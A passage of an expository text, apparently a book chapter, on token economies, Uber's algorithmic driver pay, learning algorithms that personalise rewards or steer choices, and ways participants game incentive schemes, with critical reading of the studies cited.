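In the early 1970s the Addiction Research Foundation in Toronto housed volunteers for 98 days in a small economy to test whether heavy marijuana smoking made people work less. The volunteers wove woolen belts on hand looms for 2.50 Canadian dollars apiece. Their rooms, heating and cleaning were free, and they paid for everything else, from meals to the sauna. They averaged eight hours of work a day, and some left with as much as 5,000 dollars. In three experiments with 19 or 20 people each, the researchers found no significant difference in output between those who had to smoke two marijuana cigarettes every night and those who did not.

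Everyone in the Toronto economy earned the same rate per belt, but incomes still varied widely. Kagel and Battalio compared incomes there and on a token ward at Central Islip with incomes in the United States and other market economies, and found a similar degree of inequality. The experimental economies had little or no discrimination, monopoly or costly training. Incomes differed because some people were better at the work and some preferred time off. Kagel and Battalio concluded only that equal rates need not bring equal incomes, not that the same two causes explain American inequality.

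Halfway through a pilot study for these experiments, the workers went on strike and won higher wages. A strike is easier to organize when everyone is paid the same rate, because people can compare their pay and agree on what to demand.

### Pay that software sets trip by trip

Uber used to pay drivers in Britain at a common rate. It calculated fares from distance and time and kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The software uses the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and factors Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

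Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data-protection law to get around this. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit for gig workers, which had requested records from Uber on behalf of drivers. The records covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The table gives average pay in the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation but without deducting fuel, insurance or repairs.

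| Average pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The rows differ because of the time drivers spend waiting. Dividing one row by the other suggests that drivers spent about 60 percent of their logged-in time on paid driving before the change and about 53 percent after it. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits, and a driver who looked only at pay per trip would have missed it. Adding drivers costs Uber almost nothing, since it does not pay them to wait. The equivalent on a ward would be to hand out fewer chores while keeping the wage for each chore the same.

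The averages also mix drivers who stayed with drivers who joined later. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this drop as larger than the whole sample's, but their published figures show a smaller one, perhaps because they adjusted only the whole-sample figures for inflation.

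Uber rejected the study (TaxiPoint, 2025, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop in pay*). Responding to earlier reports that it took as much as 47 percent of a fare, its spokesman had said that such cuts even out over a week and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The data support Uber on the mean share, which stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others.

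Uber's average cut per trip can stay stable while more of the total fares goes to Uber instead of drivers. Suppose Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare. Its average cut per trip is 25 percent, but it has kept £17 of £50, which is 34 percent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. In a University of Oxford summary, Binns said that the more the customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change, though inflation may explain part of that increase.

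The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Like the before-and-after ward studies, it had no comparison group, and the number of drivers, demand for rides and traffic were all changing too. The 258 drivers studied, out of roughly 100,000, had also signed up with an organization that campaigns against such practices. The link between dynamic pricing and the company's uneven cut is much better established, because the cut could not have varied under the old fixed commission.

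I would put less weight on the finding that pay became unpredictable.

Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and tested how well they predicted pay the next year. They scored the models by *R*², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on 2022. One trained on 2022 data scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. But one trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023. If the new software had broken the link between a trip and its pay, that model should have failed too. Uber had changed some fields in its records in February 2022, which may explain why the 2022 model failed. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year scored 0.89, so pay was following some rule that drivers could in principle learn again.

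### Bonuses and status tiers

Ride-hailing companies also offer bonuses for completing a set number of trips in a set period. Suppose a driver gets £60 if she finishes 40 trips by Sunday night. That averages £1.50 a trip, but she gets none of it until she finishes the 40th, so the incentive to keep driving grows as she gets closer. The bonus works out at £6 for each remaining trip when she has ten to go, and £30 when she has two. She will find it hardest to stop on Sunday evening, when she is probably also the most tired.

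A model of her habits makes it possible to get more driving out of the same £60. If she usually makes 35 trips, a target of 40 buys five extra trips at £12 each, while a target of 35 buys none. A driver who usually makes 50 would need a target of 55 for the same gain. Personal targets avoid the waste at Draper, where most of the tokens paid for work the men would have done anyway, but they also set the highest targets for the people who already drive the most.

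Status tiers, such as those in Uber's driver program, Uber Pro, rank drivers by points and ratings and give the higher ranks perks. They resemble the levels of privileges at Western State Hospital, except that a driver has to keep requalifying, so she cannot save up status and live on it, as the patient could with her 80 tokens. She can save money, because no platform can cap her bank balance or make last month's pay expire. A ride-hailing company sets her wages but not her rent, fuel or loan payments, which determine how long her savings last. The company therefore has a reason to reward her partly with something other than money.

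### Personal prices that nobody publishes

Pay can vary by trip without varying by person, if every driver gets the same offer for the same journey. Uber's chief executive described a more individual approach to investors in February 2024, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver." Binns and colleagues could measure what drivers received, but not what Uber would have offered someone else for the same trip. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term algorithmic wage discrimination for paying people different hourly rates for similar work, based on changing formulas and data about each person. She has also compared such pay to gambling.

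A company can save money by estimating the lowest pay each driver will accept. For example, one driver would take a certain kind of trip for £6, and another, who has other work, would not take it for less than £9. To get both with a published rate, the company must pay each of them £9, or £18 in all. If it can estimate their limits, it can pay £6 and £9 and keep the other £3. The whole saving comes from the driver with fewer alternatives. The same software could instead offer more to a driver who lives far from a busy area, so that a passenger gets a ride that would not be available at a flat rate. Which of these happens depends on what the company sets the model to maximize, and drivers cannot see that.

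Secrecy also makes it hard for drivers to know how accepting an offer will affect later ones. On a ward with a posted wage list, a patient who does a chore for 6 tokens does not lower tomorrow's wage by doing it. If the software learns from each response, a driver who accepts a low offer may lead it to make another. Drivers in the Oxford workshops worried instead that turning trips down would bring them fewer, and one said he accepted trips for that reason whether they suited him or not. The records fit this worry slightly better, since drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept a somewhat larger share of the trips offered. But accepting more trips also means less unpaid waiting, which could explain the pattern even if refusing carries no penalty.

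The Toronto weavers could settle a question about their pay by asking the person at the next loom, but Uber drivers needed two years of work with a nonprofit to answer one. Each data request returned 40 to 45 files with no trip identifiers, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp. Since the end of 2024 Uber has shown drivers its average cut for the week, but a driver deciding whether to accept a trip would need to know the cut on that trip and what Uber was offering other drivers for it.

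## How learning algorithms choose rewards for people

Uber keeps private how its software chooses the offers drivers see, but researchers have published other methods. In the basic procedure, the software observes a person, predicts how she would respond to each possible reward, offers one, records what she does, corrects its predictions and repeats the process.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a city has an app that encourages residents to walk to work and can pay them small sums for doing so. Each morning the app goes through five steps for every user:

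1. It collects the user's record, *x*, which holds her recent walks, the day's weather, and past offers with her response to each.
2. A model estimates *p(x, r)*, the probability that a person with record *x* will walk today if the app offers reward *r*. It makes one estimate for every reward the city allows, including no reward at all.
3. The app offers the reward with the best expected result that the budget can cover.
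4. It logs the offer and whether she walked.
5. The model adjusts its estimates to fit the new entry.

To define the best result, say the city values a walk at *v* dollars and pays the reward only to people who walk. Each walk then leaves the city *v* − *r* better off, and the expected result of offering *r* is

*p(x, r)* × (*v* − *r*)

The expected net value of offering a person a reward is *pv* − *pr*, where *p* is the probability that the person walks if offered the reward, *v* is the value of the walk and *r* is the cost of the reward. The app chooses a reward for each person to make the total over all users as large as possible while keeping expected payments within the budget. It estimates only the probabilities from data. People at the city have to decide what a walk is worth, which rewards to allow and how much to spend.

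### Who gets the dollar

Suppose the only reward is a dollar. It raises Ana's chance of walking on a given day from 0.2 to 0.5, and Ben's from 0.6 to 0.7.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking without the dollar | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of walking with the dollar | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Expected payment per offer | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Cost of each extra walk | $1.67 | $7.00 |
| Expected result without the dollar, if a walk is worth $3 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
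| Expected result with the dollar, if a walk is worth $3 | $1.00 | $1.40 |

The city gains 40 cents each time it offers Ana the dollar and would lose 40 cents each time it offered Ben one, so the app offers the dollar only to Ana. It would do the same if the city valued a walk at any amount between $1.67 and $7. If the city valued a walk at more than $7 but had little money, the app would still spend it on people like Ana first.

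Over 100 days, Ana walks about 50 times and earns $50, while Ben walks about 60 times and earns nothing. The city gets 110 walks for $50. It would get 80 if it paid nobody, and 120 for $120 if it paid both.

Whether this is fair depends partly on why the dollar gets Ana to walk. If she works nights and walking takes her more effort, the dollar makes up for some of it, and Ben loses nothing he had before. Many people would accept that. But the model measures only how much a dollar changes her chance of walking, not her effort or need. The change may be large because she is short of money or only because she enjoys getting offers. Cara, a third user, has two small children to take to school, and her chance of walking is 0.05 with or without the dollar. The app never pays her either, though she may need help more than anyone. Because the formula pays people whose behavior a dollar can change,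 it leaves out both the most reliable users and the most constrained.

Suppose a bad knee keeps Ben at home for three weeks. His record begins to look like Ana's, and when he recovers the app starts offering him a dollar to walk. After a month or two of steady walking, the offers stop. Each offer rewards him for walking that day, but over a year the pattern of offers rewards him for recent lapses. If offers regularly follow his lapses, the theory behind token economies predicts that he will lapse more often, even if he never works out the formula or sets out to cheat.

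Ben may also hear from Ana that she gets paid to walk. The 0.6 is his chance of walking when he doesn't know that a neighbor is paid for it. If the news lowers it to 0.4, the city loses 20 walks in 100 days, two-thirds of the 30 extra walks that Ana's dollars bought. The formula treats Ben's chance of walking unpaid as fixed, but the reward policy can change it.

The city can limit the damage by tying offers to circumstances instead of personal records. If a dollar makes more difference on wet days, the app can offer it to everyone when it rains. Ben can't change the weather to get more offers, and he can see why he got the dollar. But the city again pays for some walks that people would have taken anyway.

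### What it takes to learn the numbers

A real app has to estimate the probabilities in the table by making the offer on some days and withholding it on others. Each day it can either use the reward that has worked best so far or try another one to learn more. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between *exploitation* and *exploration*. Its simplest form is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler facing several of them has to decide how long to test them before settling on one. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014) applied bandit algorithms to setting pay for online piecework, where an employer has to learn which contract to offer.

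One simple method is to make the best-looking offer nine days out of ten and choose at random on the tenth. The random days guard against bad luck. Suppose the app tries the dollar on Ana three times and she stays home each time, which has a one in eight chance of happening. An app that always made the best-looking offer would stop offering her the dollar and never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

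Exploration can take a long time. By a common rule of thumb, a difference is convincing when it is at least twice its standard error, the typical size of the random error. The offer raises Ana's chance by 0.3, so the app needs about 18 days with the offer and 18 without. It raises Ben's chance by only 0.1, so the app needs about 180 of each. That takes nearly a year, and he may change jobs in that time.

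For that reason, such a system usually has to estimate Ben's response from people whose records resemble his. Ben then goes without the dollar because other people did not respond to it. If he is unlike them, the system can learn this only by making him a random offer, and an operator that wants to save money has a reason to make random offers rare.

### Practice on simulated people

Trial and error on real people becomes impractical when an algorithm has to plan a whole sequence of rewards. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) got around this by first training a neural network to imitate people. The network learned from a previous study's records of 484 people playing a simple game, predicting each person's next choice from the earlier ones. A second algorithm then played against this network for hundreds of thousands of training steps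 and learned which rewards steered the network toward a target option. The researchers tried the algorithm on people only after this training.

In the game, each person chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right, and after each choice saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the algorithm decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it could not put more rewards on the target. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70 percent of the time, although the equal rewards might suggest 50 percent.

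In simulations, the algorithm at first rewarded players for choosing the target, then did so only occasionally, which was enough to keep them choosing it. It placed the other square's rewards at moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square and collect them. When a player switched to the other square, the algorithm briefly increased the target's rewards to bring the player back. The squares were equal over the whole schedule, but players saw only the results of their own choices.

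The policy's performance depended heavily on whom it had practiced on. It reached 76 percent against the simulated people, 70 percent against real people, and only 55 percent against a simple learning formula. A policy trained on that formula did better against it but reached only 58 percent against the simulated people. A company that trains a reward policy on its eager early users should expect a similar loss when it applies the policy to everyone else.

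Dezfouli and colleagues also tried a task in which the algorithm controlled the order of events instead of the rewards. People had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The algorithm put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people had been making more mistakes, and average errors over 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The effect is small, but the algorithm had no information about the individual and used only a general pattern in how people lose concentration. A bonus that peaks on a driver's Sunday night also relies on timing.

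### A contest to steer choices

The two-square game became an international contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. Research teams submitted schedules for placing the 50 rewards, and the organizers assigned one schedule to each of 3,521 people recruited online. Some schedules fixed every reward in advance, while others adjusted the rewards in response to the player's choices.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, which used hand-written rules and no machine learning to give the player a pattern to discover. At first, every second choice of the target was rewarded, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, and toward the end rewards became more frequent again. If the player chose the other side, the pattern paused until they chose the target again. Most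 rewards on the other side were scheduled for moments when the target also carried a reward, so a player following the pattern missed them.

Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' own account, reports that the same team's best fixed schedule drew about 64 percent, roughly level with the best fixed entry in the contest. Responding to each player therefore added about six percentage points. The team got the idea for the pattern from colleagues who tested early versions and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

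The players gained nothing from the logic they had worked out, collecting about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. The loss was a few cents and fell mainly on the people who had done what the schedule encouraged.

The result does not establish Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' conclusion that people value regularity for its own sake. The schedule also hid rewards on the other side, and in each player's experience the target paid more per choice. A player who cared only about money and judged by experience would also have preferred the target. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for predictable events from a sense of control or from ordinary reinforcement. A schedule that rewarded the target just as often but at irregular intervals would help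 to distinguish these explanations.

The hand-written rules did about as well as the learned policy of Dezfouli and colleagues, although their scores are not strictly comparable because they faced different players. A regulator that inspected only systems with machine learning would miss hand-written schedules like the winning one. Covert steering is also hard to detect from the outside, and *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up to the Dezfouli experiments, starts from the premise that no practical method exists for doing so. It proposes an audit that replaces the large model that imitates a player with a network of four units, small enough for an analyst to map the full effect of a given schedule on its preferences.

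### The same method with a different goal

Dezfouli and colleagues also had their algorithm play a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to the algorithm. The amount sent tripled, and the algorithm chose what share to return. The researchers trained one version to keep as much as it could and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Both came closer to their goals than a partner that returned money at random.

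The selfish version paid back generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version also paid generously at the start, because it needed people to send enough to leave something to share. A person in the second round would have had trouble telling which version she was playing. The two versions differed in the goal the researchers had set, and generous early repayments are poor evidence of what that goal was.

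In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) set the algorithm's goal entirely in the participants' favor. Four people share a pool that starts at 200 units. In each round, an allocation rule hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and how many to keep as earnings. Returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200 units and cannot recover once it is empty. Each player earns the most in the short run by returning nothing, but if everyone does that, the pool runs out and no one can earn any more.

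The fixed rules that Koster and colleagues used for comparison all fit one formula. If *R* is the size of the pool, *c* is what a player returned in the previous round and *C* is what all four returned, the player receives

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*

With *w* = 1, everyone gets an equal share whatever they do, like the Draper men when they got tokens without having to earn them. With *w* = 0, each player's share depends entirely on what they returned. Forty groups played under each rule, and forty under an even mixture of the two.

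Equal shares usually led to collapse, and only 5 percent of those games reached the fortieth round with all four players still receiving something. The fully conditional rule kept 60 percent of games going, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so he had nothing to return and was permanently excluded. Under the even mixture, all four players remained in 30 percent of games.

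The learned policy was trained, like the earlier one, on simulated players that imitated humans. It gave people about 150 percent more in total than the fully conditional rule, the best fixed rule. It also divided earnings more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4 under the fixed rule (0 is perfect equality). At least one player was still active at the end of 65 percent of the games, and all four were still active in more than half of those.

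The policy punished players only briefly. A player who returned nothing usually got nothing for one to five rounds, then a generous offer that gave him something to return. The policy was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Fines on a ward could work the same way, with a short penalty followed by an early chance to earn again. The experiment is some evidence that permanent exclusion harms the group as well as the person excluded.

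Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule to imitate what they had seen. They kept the formula above and let *w* depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

With a full pool, *w* is 1 and every player gets the same amount. With 190 units in the pool, *w* is about 0.32. At 150 units it is 0.002, so what a player gets depends almost entirely on what they returned last time. In a second experiment with new players, this rule produced about as much as the learned policy and divided it more equally. A retrained learned policy later earned somewhat more than the simple rule, again with more inequality.

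Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. But they had also read an explanation of how it worked, whereas the researchers told players under the learned policy only its goal. Players may therefore have liked the rule itself or just knowing how it worked. In either case, it makes sense for an operator to use the learned policy to find out what works, then write a rule that people can read. Judging by the final comparison, this would reduce output slightly.

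The simple rule guarantees everyone an equal share when there is plenty and almost nothing when there is little, which would be hard to defend outside a game because a guarantee matters most when there is little. The experiments cannot show how this would affect people who need the money for food, because the 4,952 participants, all in Britain or the United States, played for about half an hour for a modest bonus. It is also unclear whether a single pool is a good model of a real economy. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) considers the case where people draw on many small, overlapping pools, and treats it as an open question whether an adaptive rule can sustain cooperation there.

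### Paying people to think when it matters

A policy can also vary its rewards by task and treat every person alike. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used this approach on people who work with an AI adviser and accept its answers too readily. Their explanation is that thinking takes effort. Let *γ* be the payment for a right answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one and *λ* the cost of the effort. A person who would be right with probability *P*ₕ on her own gains by accepting the AI's answer whenever the AI's probability of being right, *P*ₐ, satisfies

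*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of working out an answer is equivalent to losing 1 penny. Someone who would be right 70 percent of the time should accept the AI's answer even if it is right only about 53 percent of the time, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort at that rate of pay. A bonus *θ* for solving a problem correctly without the AI removes this incentive to accept less accurate answers when *θ* = *λ*/*P*ₕ, where *λ* is the 1 penny of effort and *P*ₕ is the person's 70 percent chance of being right. Here the bonus is about 1.4 pence.

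Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred images with advice from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence plus a 3-pence bonus for each image they solved themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Participants could see the confidence level and the bonus before they chose.

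| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answers. The targeted bonus raised accuracy on the images where human judgment was most useful. The bonus on every image did not, partly because many people claimed to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer. But the targeted bonus also led people to reject advice they should have taken. Where the AI was usually better than people, they accepted its answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent without a bonus.

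The gain in overall accuracy is only one percentage point, and it is less certain than Holstein and colleagues report. They give an effect of 0.09 standard deviations with a *t* statistic of 5.04, which would be very strong evidence. But with 60 people in each group, an effect that small would ordinarily give a *t* of about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance. Their weighting of participants seems to have treated the groups as much larger than they were. By the same check, the gain on images where people beat the AI is suggestive but unproven, while the drop in acceptance is too large to put down to chance.

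The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people got through fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without any bonus. An operator who needs a fixed set of cases decided well, such as a hospital reading scans, might still want the bonus, but one who needs as many right answers as possible in a limited time would not.

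The researchers set the bonus rule in advance, and it did not learn. It based each offer on the AI's confidence about the image, not on anything about the participant. Like the dollar on rainy days, the offer was the same for everyone who saw the same image, and nobody could earn a better one by doing badly first.

### From the laboratory to daily life

These experiments took place in a kind of closed setting, because the algorithm controlled every reward in the two-square game while a person played. A walking app cannot control rain, a late bus or a sick child, so effects found in the laboratory, like those found on wards, should be smaller in daily life.

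Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that gives some idea of how much smaller effects may be outside the laboratory. Their schedule moved choices by 1.16 standard deviations. The meta-analysis covered *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented, and found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The true average could be as high as 0.14. Nudges are not rewards, and the studies differ in many other ways, so the ratio of the two effects can't be used to estimate how much a laboratory result would shrink in practice. The gap is still a reason not to assume a laboratory-sized effect in a business plan.

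The money in these studies is another problem. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb, often without explaining the amount. They also note that for a paid online worker playing a doctor or a judge, the fee may matter more than the stakes of the decision. A small bonus could influence someone classifying images for a few pence each more than a radiologist who worries about missing a tumor. Larger sums might also make people more careful, and a player with a week's wages at stake would probably have tested the other square more often.

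Health researchers have moved learning algorithms from the laboratory into randomized trials. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial by a team that included Google researchers. Apps that pay their users could copy the design of an earlier trial, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, which followed people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group got a weekly message asking about their mood, another got a randomly chosen motivational message every day, and a third got a daily message selected by the algorithm. Comparing the random and selected messages isolates what the learning adds. A company that compared its learned rewards only with no rewards could not separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of the money.

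Those daily texts were messages rather than payments, which makes the algorithm's problem easier. Sending one more text costs almost nothing, so the cost term in the walking app's formula is close to zero, and a better-written reminder for one person leaves no one else with less money. Message trials therefore provide evidence about whether software can learn what motivates a person, but weaker evidence about what happens when it decides who gets paid.

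Programs that pay people for exercise have mostly used simpler rules. *Tracked Physical Activity Levels Before and After a Change in Incentive Strategy*, a study of a British rewards app, cites research on a Canadian program that reduced its rewards over time. That research found that the number of points mattered less than their type, timing and content. If that is generally true, a learning algorithm could improve such programs without spending more by choosing when to make an offer and what kind. However, in *Fixed Versus Lottery Incentives for Promoting Engagement With a Cadence-Based Smartphone App*, Hayashi, Imai and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people fixed payments and lottery prizes in turn and found no significant difference in their steps, distance or weekly challenges. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

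Operators can also target rewards by hand, without a model. In *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives*, Joo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined a community health program that offered double points to encourage its less engaged members to be more active. This resembles the policy of paying Ana, except that the program selected people by category instead of by prediction. The study was retrospective and did not assign the points at random, so some of any gain could be ordinary recovery from a low point, as on the hospital unit chosen for its high incident rate. To measure the effect of the extra points, the program would have to withhold them from a randomly chosen group of its least active members.

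## How participants game the measure

A program that gives double points to its least active members, like the one Joo and colleagues examined, gives its active members a reason to slow down. Slowing down for this reason is one form of *gaming*, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. People can also fake the rewarded act, do it carelessly, or get other people's tokens by trade or theft. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

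### Faking the act

The clearest example of gaming from a ward is John, the patient who stopped calling himself the United States government so that he could get cigarettes. The nurse could hear which name he used but could not check what he believed, so using the right name was enough. This is a textbook anecdote about one man. Holstein and colleagues have firmer evidence from their image experiment, in which many people claimed the bonus for solving an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer.

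Prisoners have reason to fake their mood as well as their conduct. Ayllon writes that inmates in group counseling are often reluctant to go beyond superficial talk because they fear that expressing negative feelings will count against their record of good behavior. A counselor who judged them by what they said in the group would think they were doing better than they were. This is Ayllon's general impression of prisons, and he gives no figures.

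The usual remedy is to reward only what someone can check. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, wants programs that reward people for staying off drugs to use objective verification, which in practice often means a urine test. The morning checks at Draper worked the same way. The officer inspected the bed, so a participant could pass only by making it or getting someone else to make it.

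The Italian prison program that Pascale and colleagues studied relied partly on the men's own nightly reports, which are much easier to fake. A man who admitted to a fight lost his sticker but could still earn praise for telling the truth. Rewarding honesty this way depends on staff already knowing what happened, as they often will on a small, closely watched unit.

### More work of lower quality

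Cotler and colleagues ran a token economy in a state hospital classroom for disturbed adolescents in 1972. They designed it to raise productivity in classwork. According to Ayllon, the students produced more work, but its quality fell.

A count of finished work does not show a drop in accuracy. For example, a student who used to finish 10 problems and get 9 right might now finish 20 and get 11 right. His output has doubled, but he has only two more right answers and makes nine mistakes instead of one.

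This is the best documented of the four kinds of gaming, because the researchers measured quality as well as quantity. It also requires the least bad intent. Students who learn that finished work earns tokens will naturally hurry, and some may never notice that they have become careless. Cotler and colleagues subtitled their report "A Lesson in Training Student and Teacher," which puts part of the responsibility on the adults.

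Rewarding right answers removes most of the gain from rushing, although students may then pick the easiest problems. In a related 1974 study, Ayllon and a colleague strengthened schoolchildren's academic performance to eliminate discipline problems. A child can sit quietly without learning anything, but would find it harder to answer questions correctly all morning without paying attention.

Some activities have no right answers to count. *Establishing a Token Economy in a Psychiatric Unit* (Birath and Hendrick, 2024) describes a current program at a Los Angeles hospital where nurses stamp stars on patients' cards for acts such as joining therapy groups, taking medication and showering. If attending a group is enough to earn the star, a patient who dozes through it earns the same as one who talks. If nurses awarded stars only for real participation, they would have to judge what counts, and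 patients could no longer be sure what earns a star.

### Trading and stealing tokens

The Los Angeles unit prints each patient's name on their card. Birath and Hendrick explain that this makes the stars non-transferable and avoids a secondary "black market" among patients. In *The Token Economy*, Doll, McLaughlin and Barretto (2013) advise teachers to choose tokens that children cannot easily copy. Forged tokens would have the same effect as the free ones at Draper.

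Clinics that serve drug users worry more about what clients do with the rewards. *Readiness to implement contingency management to promote PrEP initiation and adherence* is a survey of barriers to programs that reward people who inject drugs for taking medication that prevents HIV. The concern that clients might sell or trade their rewards for drugs had an average score of 2.6, third among the general barriers and just behind doubts that the research applied to everyday clients (2.9) and worry about what happens once the rewards stop (2.8).

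All of this shows what staff feared, but none of it records an actual sale or forgery, so the case for a black market is weaker than the case for careless classwork. The precautions are also incomplete, because a name on a card stops a patient from selling stars but not the hand cream or snacks she bought with them.

Stopping trade keeps patients from practicing something they will need after discharge, such as swapping a snack for help with a letter. Ayllon argues that normal social life depends heavily on being able to exchange goods for services, favors and other goods, and he valued token economies partly because they made such exchange possible. When a patient sells her tokens, someone has still washed or worked to earn them. Theft does more damage than trade, because the person who did the work goes without the reward and has less reason to do it again.

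### Failing on purpose

Some hospitals charged patients tokens for food and beds, and Wexler asks how long they could deny these basics to a patient who did not respond. If patients knew that the hospital would eventually provide food and beds free, he asks, would they deliberately fail for the required period so that they never had to earn them again? He does not describe anyone doing so.

At Patton State Hospital in California, three meals and permission to go to bed cost a patient four tokens a day. Suppose she found each day without these basics as bad as ten days of chores, and the hospital gave up after seven days. Failing on purpose would then be about as bad as 70 days of chores, so it would be worthwhile only if she expected to stay longer than that. Many patients on token wards had been there for years, so the strategy could have tempted them.

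A humane hospital would give in sooner, because it cannot let a patient go hungry for a week. But if it gave in after two days, failing would cost only 20 days' worth of chores. A hospital can avoid the problem by providing food and beds to everyone from the start, because patients then have nothing to gain by failing.

Software can create the same incentive without anyone writing it into a rule. The walking app started paying Ben after his bad knee made him look like he needed encouragement. If a ride-hailing company sets a driver's bonus target just above her usual number of trips, she has a reason to take fewer. A driver who usually makes 50 trips a week and gets a target of 55 could cut back to 35 until her target fell to 40, then collect the bonus for much less driving. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In the meantime she would lose the fares on 15 trips a week, so drivers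 who live on their earnings could rarely afford it.

### When faking pays

A simple model covers the choice between honest effort and faking. Let *r* be the reward, *e* the cost of the effort, *c* the cost of faking and *p* the chance that the operator detects the fake and pays nothing. Then

honest effort pays *r* − *e*

faking pays (1 − *p*)*r* − *c*

Suppose a chore earns 8 tokens, the effort is worth 6 to the patient, and the bother of pretending is worth 1.

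| Chance of detection | Honest effort pays | Faking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.625 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 |

Faking is the better choice whenever *p* is below (*e* − *c*)/*r*, which here is 5/8. An operator who catches one fake in ten will get a lot of faking, while one who catches eight in ten should get honest work. The operator can also change the other terms. If better equipment or a shorter task cuts the effort *e* from 6 to 3, the threshold drops to 2/8, and catching a little over one fake in four is enough.

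Doubling the reward to 16 also lowers the threshold, to 5/16, because a larger reward gives cheats more to lose as well as more to gain. HHS recommends that drug programs verify the behavior and make rewards large enough to reinforce it, and in this model the two recommendations support each other.

A bigger reward encourages faking among people who cannot do the task. Suppose the reward is 8 tokens, but illness makes the effort equivalent to losing 20. Honest work would leave the patient 12 tokens worse off, so she will either fake it or do nothing. Even with an 80 percent chance of detection, she gains an average of 0.6 tokens by faking, and doubling the reward raises that to 2.2. Closer checking would only ensure that she gets nothing, so she needs a different task.

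A fine would deter her, because at that level of detection even a one-token fine would make faking a loss. But fines can damage relationships. Doll and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Iwata and Bailey in a special education classroom. Rewards and fines improved behavior equally, but the teacher was more negative with the students when using fines.

The model leaves out pride, habit and conscience. The men at Draper did about two-thirds of their morning tasks when they earned no tokens for doing them and lost none for skipping them. The model is therefore better at predicting how a change in the rules will affect faking than how many people will fake.

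### Drivers who act together

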